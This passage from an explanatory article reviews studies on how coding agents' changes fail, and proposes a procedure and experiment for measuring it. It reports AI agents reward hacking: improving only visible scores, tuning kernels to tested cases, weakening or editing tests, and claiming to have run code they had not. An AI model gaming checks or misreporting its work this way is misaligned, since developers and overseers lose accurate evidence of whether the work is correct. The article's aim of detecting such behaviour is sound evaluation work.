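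By this definition, 73.8% of the kernel optimizations were reward hacking. The researchers also used 10 problems from ALE-Bench, a set of hard scheduling, packing and similar puzzles. The agent saw its score on a few test cases, and the researchers scored its program on the full set. In 46.8% of these optimizations, only the visible score improved.

The problem got worse as agents kept searching, rising from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100 steps on the kernels. The paper's abstract calls these figures the percentage of reward hacking, but its results section calls them the gap between success on the proxy and success on the real task. These can differ because subtracting one success rate from the other lets a task where only training got faster cancel out a task where only the kernel did. This may be why 57.8% is lower than 73.8%, although every run lasted 100 steps.

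Longer searches can produce more hacks even if the agent's behavior stays the same. Suppose each attempt at a hard task has a 10% chance of passing honestly and a 2% chance of passing through a shortcut, and the search stops at the first pass. The share of tasks that end in a shortcut is 2% with one attempt and about 15% with up to 20 attempts.

Reward-hacking rates on the kernels poorly predicted those on ALE-Bench. Without any safeguard, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on the kernels (84.0%), followed by Gemini 3 Pro (81.0%) and GPT-5.1-Codex (70.5%). The order was reversed on ALE-Bench, where GPT-5.1-Codex had a rate of 55.7%, Gemini 3 Pro 43.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 33.3%, though ten problems are too few to establish a ranking. When the agent also had to review its work for signs of hacking each time its visible score improved, the average rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernels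 but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

Replacing a kernel resembles an incremental edit because the agent changes one part of an existing system, and that part is useful only if it works with the rest. Software teams would also recognize some of the shortcuts an agent might take, such as tuning a kernel for a few input sizes or turning off gradient calculation, which is necessary for training but may not be for an isolated speed test.

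However, the kernel agents did not have to navigate a large codebase or interpret a vague request. They also had a goal that an honest engineer can easily fail to meet. If an operation takes 2% of training time, a kernel that runs twice as fast shortens training by only 1%, which normal variation between runs could hide. That kernel would be sound work, but it could still count as reward hacking. Bug fixes don't have this problem, since users can usually tell whether the bug is gone.

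### What maintainers reject

A patch can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the code's maintainers. In an experiment published in March 2026, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. Five models wrote the patches, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the maintainers were not told which patches were AI-written.

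The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. With an adjustment for this strictness, they would have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. After the adjustment, the models' average acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their test pass rate. Without it, the gap would have been 35 points. The adjustment is rough because the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points.

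The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not solve the problem or broke other code. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, so not every rejection was an end-to-end failure. Agents also got only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after comments. A team that uses review as a measure should therefore record why the maintainers rejected each patch and whether the agent could fix it.

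### Repeated changes to one codebase

Some faults appear only when somebody builds on the change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models write programs from an empty folder and then extend them several times. One task begins as a search tool for Python files, and later steps add other programming languages, searches by code structure, and automatic fixes. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 steps in total, and agents never see its tests.

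GPT-5.5 passed the core tests, which cover behavior the specification explicitly mentions or shows, in 66.8% of the steps. It passed every test of the new features in 28.1%, and every test including the regression tests in 14.8%. The last two figures were the highest of any model. Its success rate was therefore more than four times as high by the easiest standard as by the hardest. Test gaming is unlikely to explain this gap, because the agents had no test suite to game.

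The code also became harder to maintain. In 77% of the runs, more of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. Telling the agents to write better code made their initial code cleaner but did not slow the decline.

These agents had to build on their own early designs, which would not happen in a team's established repository. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated the effect of inherited code from the difficulty of the task. They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, with the same request and hidden tests, starting once from the developers' earlier work and once from their own.

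In one sequence, the agent's first change handled line breaks incorrectly and failed its hidden tests. The agent succeeded at the second change when it started from the developers' code, but failed when it started from its own code because it reused the faulty logic.

Across 1,996 such pairs, agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own work. The difference was 14.0 points if all the earlier tests also had to pass. In two-thirds of the cases, the agent's own code already failed some earlier tests. When it passed them all, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a margin of error from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. This gives teams a reason to check each change before asking for the next. The projects were small, though, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python.

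Cuadron and Gupta tested how much such a check helps. Their agents completed 51% of the 20-request chains on average without being told about failures. They then told the agent whenever its work on a request failed verification and gave it one chance to repair the work, without saying what was wrong. Completion rose by 1 to 22 points, depending on the model. But the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked also rose, by 3 to 9 points, so a team needs to rerun its regression tests after a repair.

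### Fixes and reverts after merging

Some failures reach users and show up only when a developer fixes or reverts the change. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed merged pull requests from 2025 for 30 days. Of those by agents, 22.9% were followed by a fix that touched at least one of the same files, but only 4.5% were followed by a fix that corrected the agent's change, as judged by people and a language model. A team that counted every later fix to the same files as a correction would get a rate about five times too high.

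Over a period with data for both agents and people, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.39. Half of the fixes came in the first week.

Revert rates differ between agents. According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), projects reverted pull requests by OpenAI's Codex within 90 days about half as often as people's, and those by Cognition's Devin about 1.3 times as often. The study could not distinguish the other three agents' revert rates from people's. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that the agent OpenHands had a revert rate 34% higher than people's. In a small sample, OpenHands commits also added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for people's commits, so the size of the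 changes might explain part of the difference.

The result can also depend on the statistical method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) studied how long merged code lasts before somebody modifies it. It compared Devin's code with human code in 22 reasonable ways. When each line counted as independent evidence, developers seemed to modify Devin's code sooner in 15 of the 22 analyses. But one commit often changes many lines in the same repository, so those lines aren't independent. After a correction for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses still showed a difference, no more than chance would produce. A team should therefore decide in advance how long to follow each change, what counts as a fix, and whether to count lines or whole changes.

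Fixes and reverts come too late and miss too many faults to be the main measure. Developers may never notice a fault, or may work around it. Fixes and reverts are most useful for showing what the team's other checks miss.

### A procedure for incremental edits

Suppose a team asks an agent to add discount codes to an online shop. The following table shows checks that the team could run.

| Check | Example | Can the agent see it while working? |
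|---|---|---|
| Visible tests for the change | A valid code takes 10% off one item | Yes |
| Held-out tests that combine the change with existing features | A customer pays in another currency with a code, then returns one of two items | No |
| Regression tests | An order without a code costs the same as before | Usually |
| End-to-end check | A tester buys an item with a code in a copy of the shop and gets the right receipt | No |
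| Later record | Developers fix or revert the change within 30 days | No |

Somebody other than the agent should write the held-out tests, preferably before seeing the agent's code. The tests should require only what the request and the shop's existing behavior imply, or honest solutions will fail them. The team can catch many unfair tests by having a developer implement a few requests independently and running the tests on that code. The team should also run every test from a clean copy, in case the agent has edited the tests in its working folder.

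The end-to-end check needs its own definition of success, written down before the work starts. In the shop, success might mean that the customer pays the right amount, the accounts record it correctly and refunds work. If a full check of every change is impractical, the team can check a random sample. If it checked only the changes that look suspicious, it could not estimate the failure rate for the rest.

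The team should record the model, scaffold and prompt for each change, since all three can alter an agent's behavior. It also needs to record each change's size and type. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes but only 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their performance improvements.

Human-written changes should go through the same checks. Otherwise the team can't tell how many failures are due to the agent and how many to a fragile codebase or faulty tests. Developers may keep the hardest tasks for themselves, so the fairest comparison would assign suitable tasks to people and agents at random. If that isn't practical, the team can at least compare changes of similar size and type.

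A reviewer should read the code and the agent's record for every change that passes its task tests but fails a later check. The reviewer should determine whether the agent made an honest mistake or cheated by hard-coding an answer, weakening a test or claiming to have run something it had not. The reviewer should also read a random sample of the changes that worked, since an agent can cheat and still deliver a working feature.

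### A worked example

In an invented example, a team applies this procedure to 400 changes. Of these, 320 pass their task tests, and 272 of those 320 also work end to end. None of the 80 changes that fail their task tests work end to end. The task success rate is 80% and the end-to-end success rate is 68%, a gap of 12 percentage points.

The team will often want to know instead how likely a change that passes its tests is to be faulty. Here, 48 of the 320 passing changes are faulty, or 15% (95% interval about 11.5% to 19.3%). Reviewers who read the 48 failures attribute eight to cheating and 40 to honest mistakes, so the cheating rate among passing changes is 2.5% (interval about 1.3% to 4.9%).

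Both intervals assume that the changes are independent, and the second also assumes that the reviewers catch all the cheating. If they catch only half, the true rate is about 5%.

The average also conceals differences between small and large edits. Suppose the results by size were as follows.

| Lines changed | Changes | Passed task tests | Worked end to end | Passing changes that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
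| Under 20 | 200 | 172 | 158 | 14 (8%) |
| 20 to 100 | 140 | 110 | 91 | 19 (17%) |
| Over 100 | 60 | 38 | 23 | 15 (39%) |
| All | 400 | 320 | 272 | 48 (15%) |

A developer who relied on the 15% average would review small edits more than necessary and large ones too little. The failure rate for large edits is imprecise, with an interval of about 26% to 55%, but it is clearly higher than the rate for small ones. A shift in the mix of edit sizes can also distort comparisons between quarters. If the next 320 passing changes were 100 small, 110 medium and 110 large, the overall failure rate would rise from 15% to 22% even if the agent did no worse at any size.

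Suppose the team's developers wrote 200 changes, of which 170 passed their task tests and 17 of those failed end to end. Their failure rate is 10%, compared with the agent's 15%. The 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the developers may be no better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the team would need about 680 passing changes from each group.

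### Why the gap does not measure cheating

In the example, five out of six failures behind the 12-point gap are honest mistakes. The gap can shrink while cheating rises. Suppose a year later 320 of another 400 changes pass, and a better model makes 20 honest mistakes but cheats 16 times. The gap falls from 12 points to 9, while the cheating rate doubles from 2.5% to 5% of passing changes. A manager who tracked only the gap would wrongly conclude that the agent had become more trustworthy.

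The gap can also conceal failures. In the example, no change works if it fails its task tests, but real tests sometimes reject good work. If 20 of the 80 rejected changes actually worked, the end-to-end success rate would be 73% and the gap only 7 points. The 48 faulty changes would still have passed. The team should therefore report both kinds of error:

gap = share that pass but do not work − share that work but do not pass

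Here this is 12% − 5% = 7 points.

The gap also leaves out cheating on changes that work, such as copying a fix or disabling an unrelated test, and cheating on changes that still fail their task tests. The eight cases in the example therefore include only cheating that produced a passing but faulty change. To estimate all cheating, reviewers would also have to read samples from the other two groups.

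### How the measure loses its value

A team that tracks the gap will probably use it to choose agents, prompts and settings, and each such choice makes the measure less reliable. Suppose a team tries ten equally good prompts, each with a true failure rate of 15%, and checks 100 passing changes for each. The best prompt will show a failure rate of about 10% by chance alone. The team would think it had eliminated a third of the failures, but the rate would return to about 15% in later use. The team can avoid this mistake by testing the winning prompt on new changes before reporting a figure.

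If a team repeatedly keeps whichever agent or prompt scores best on the held-out tests, it can also end up favoring ones suited to those particular tests, even if no one leaked them. For example, if the held-out tests for payments always use a refund, an agent or prompt that handles refunds well will win even if it neglects exchanges.

Feedback to the agent makes hidden tests visible sooner. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments with two models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as telling the agent three times that its work was wrong. A team will therefore want to name the failing tests so that the agent can repair the code. But once the team has named them, the agent's score on those tests is no longer evidence of how it handles situations it hasn't seen.

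The Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed way of rewarding a coding agent stays effective as the agent becomes more capable, so developers must keep improving their checks. Its evidence comes from training, which optimizes against a measure far more heavily than a team does when choosing between two products. A team can still apply the idea with little effort by moving old held-out tests into the regression suite, writing new ones for each batch of changes, and reserving some checks that it never uses to choose or instruct agents. If the failure rate is much lower on the old checks than on the reserved ones, the old checks have lost much of their value.

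Replacing the tests makes results harder to compare from year to year, since the new tests may be more difficult. To tell whether the agent or the tests caused a difference, the team can run a sample of its earlier changes through the new tests or give the older agent some of the new tasks.

### The missing experiment

Even with careful tracking, the team could not tell whether editing existing code makes its agent cheat more or less. To find out, researchers would have to have the same agent build the same feature both from scratch and as an edit. The studies described so far come close in different ways, but none makes that comparison.

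In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the surrounding code while keeping the task and hidden tests fixed. They asked four agents to add a feature to a small web application. In one version of the application, they removed all examples of similar features. In others, they rewrote the examples in a different style, such as returning an ID as text. The hidden tests accepted either style. When every example used the style an agent would not have chosen by itself, the agents followed the examples in 359 of 360 trials. Existing code can therefore strongly affect what an agent writes, though the experiment did not measure cheating.

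To run the missing experiment, researchers could start with a program such as the online shop and remove one feature, the discount codes. In the edit condition, the agent gets the rest of the source code and adds the feature. In the from-scratch condition, the agent gets an empty folder and writes the feature as a separate module. The agent can call the rest of the shop through a documented interface but can't read or change the code behind it. The researchers then connect the module to the shop and run the same held-out tests as in the edit condition.

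The specification would have to define how the feature connects to the shop, because the tests could not otherwise run on both versions. The researchers would also keep the following the same:

- the model, scaffold and effort setting
- the prompt and the number of attempts
- the visible tests, and whether the agent can edit them
- the option to stop and report a problem

Researchers should use unpublished features and remove later versions from the repository history, so that agents can't retrieve a solution in one condition but not the other.

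Comparing these two conditions would separate the effect of existing code from that of task size, because the agent writes about the same amount in both. It wouldn't explain results from benchmarks such as SpecBench, where the agent builds an entire system. For that, the researchers could add a third condition in which the agent writes a complete small shop, including discount codes, from an empty folder. Comparing the second and third conditions would show the effect of building a whole program.

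Each feature should come in two versions, one with correct tests and one with a contradictory test, as in ImpossibleBench. The version with correct tests measures how often the agent cheats when it can succeed honestly, but it needs reviewers to identify the cheating, and they may miss more of it in a large repository. Researchers could measure this by planting known examples of cheating in both from-scratch and existing-codebase tasks and counting how many the reviewers find.

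Pan and colleagues' analysis is a good model. They ran the first change in each sequence twice from identical code, and the results differed by 1.8 points, which indicates how much results can vary when nothing has changed. They compared each agent with itself on the same task using McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs with different outcomes. In the missing experiment, those pairs would be the features on which the agent cheated in one condition but not the other. Pan and colleagues also accounted for results from the same repository tending to be similar.

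The experiment would need to be fairly large. If agents cheat on 5% of ordinary tasks in one condition and 2.5% in the other, the researchers would need about 900 pairs of runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the outcomes within each pair are unrelated. For contradictory tests, where cheating is more common, about 390 pairs would be enough to detect a difference between 50% and 40%. Running a few features many times would be less informative than running a varied set, because the result from one repository could depend on a detail that other repositories do not share. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, moving a single example to another file changed how often agents copied it from 0% to 100%.
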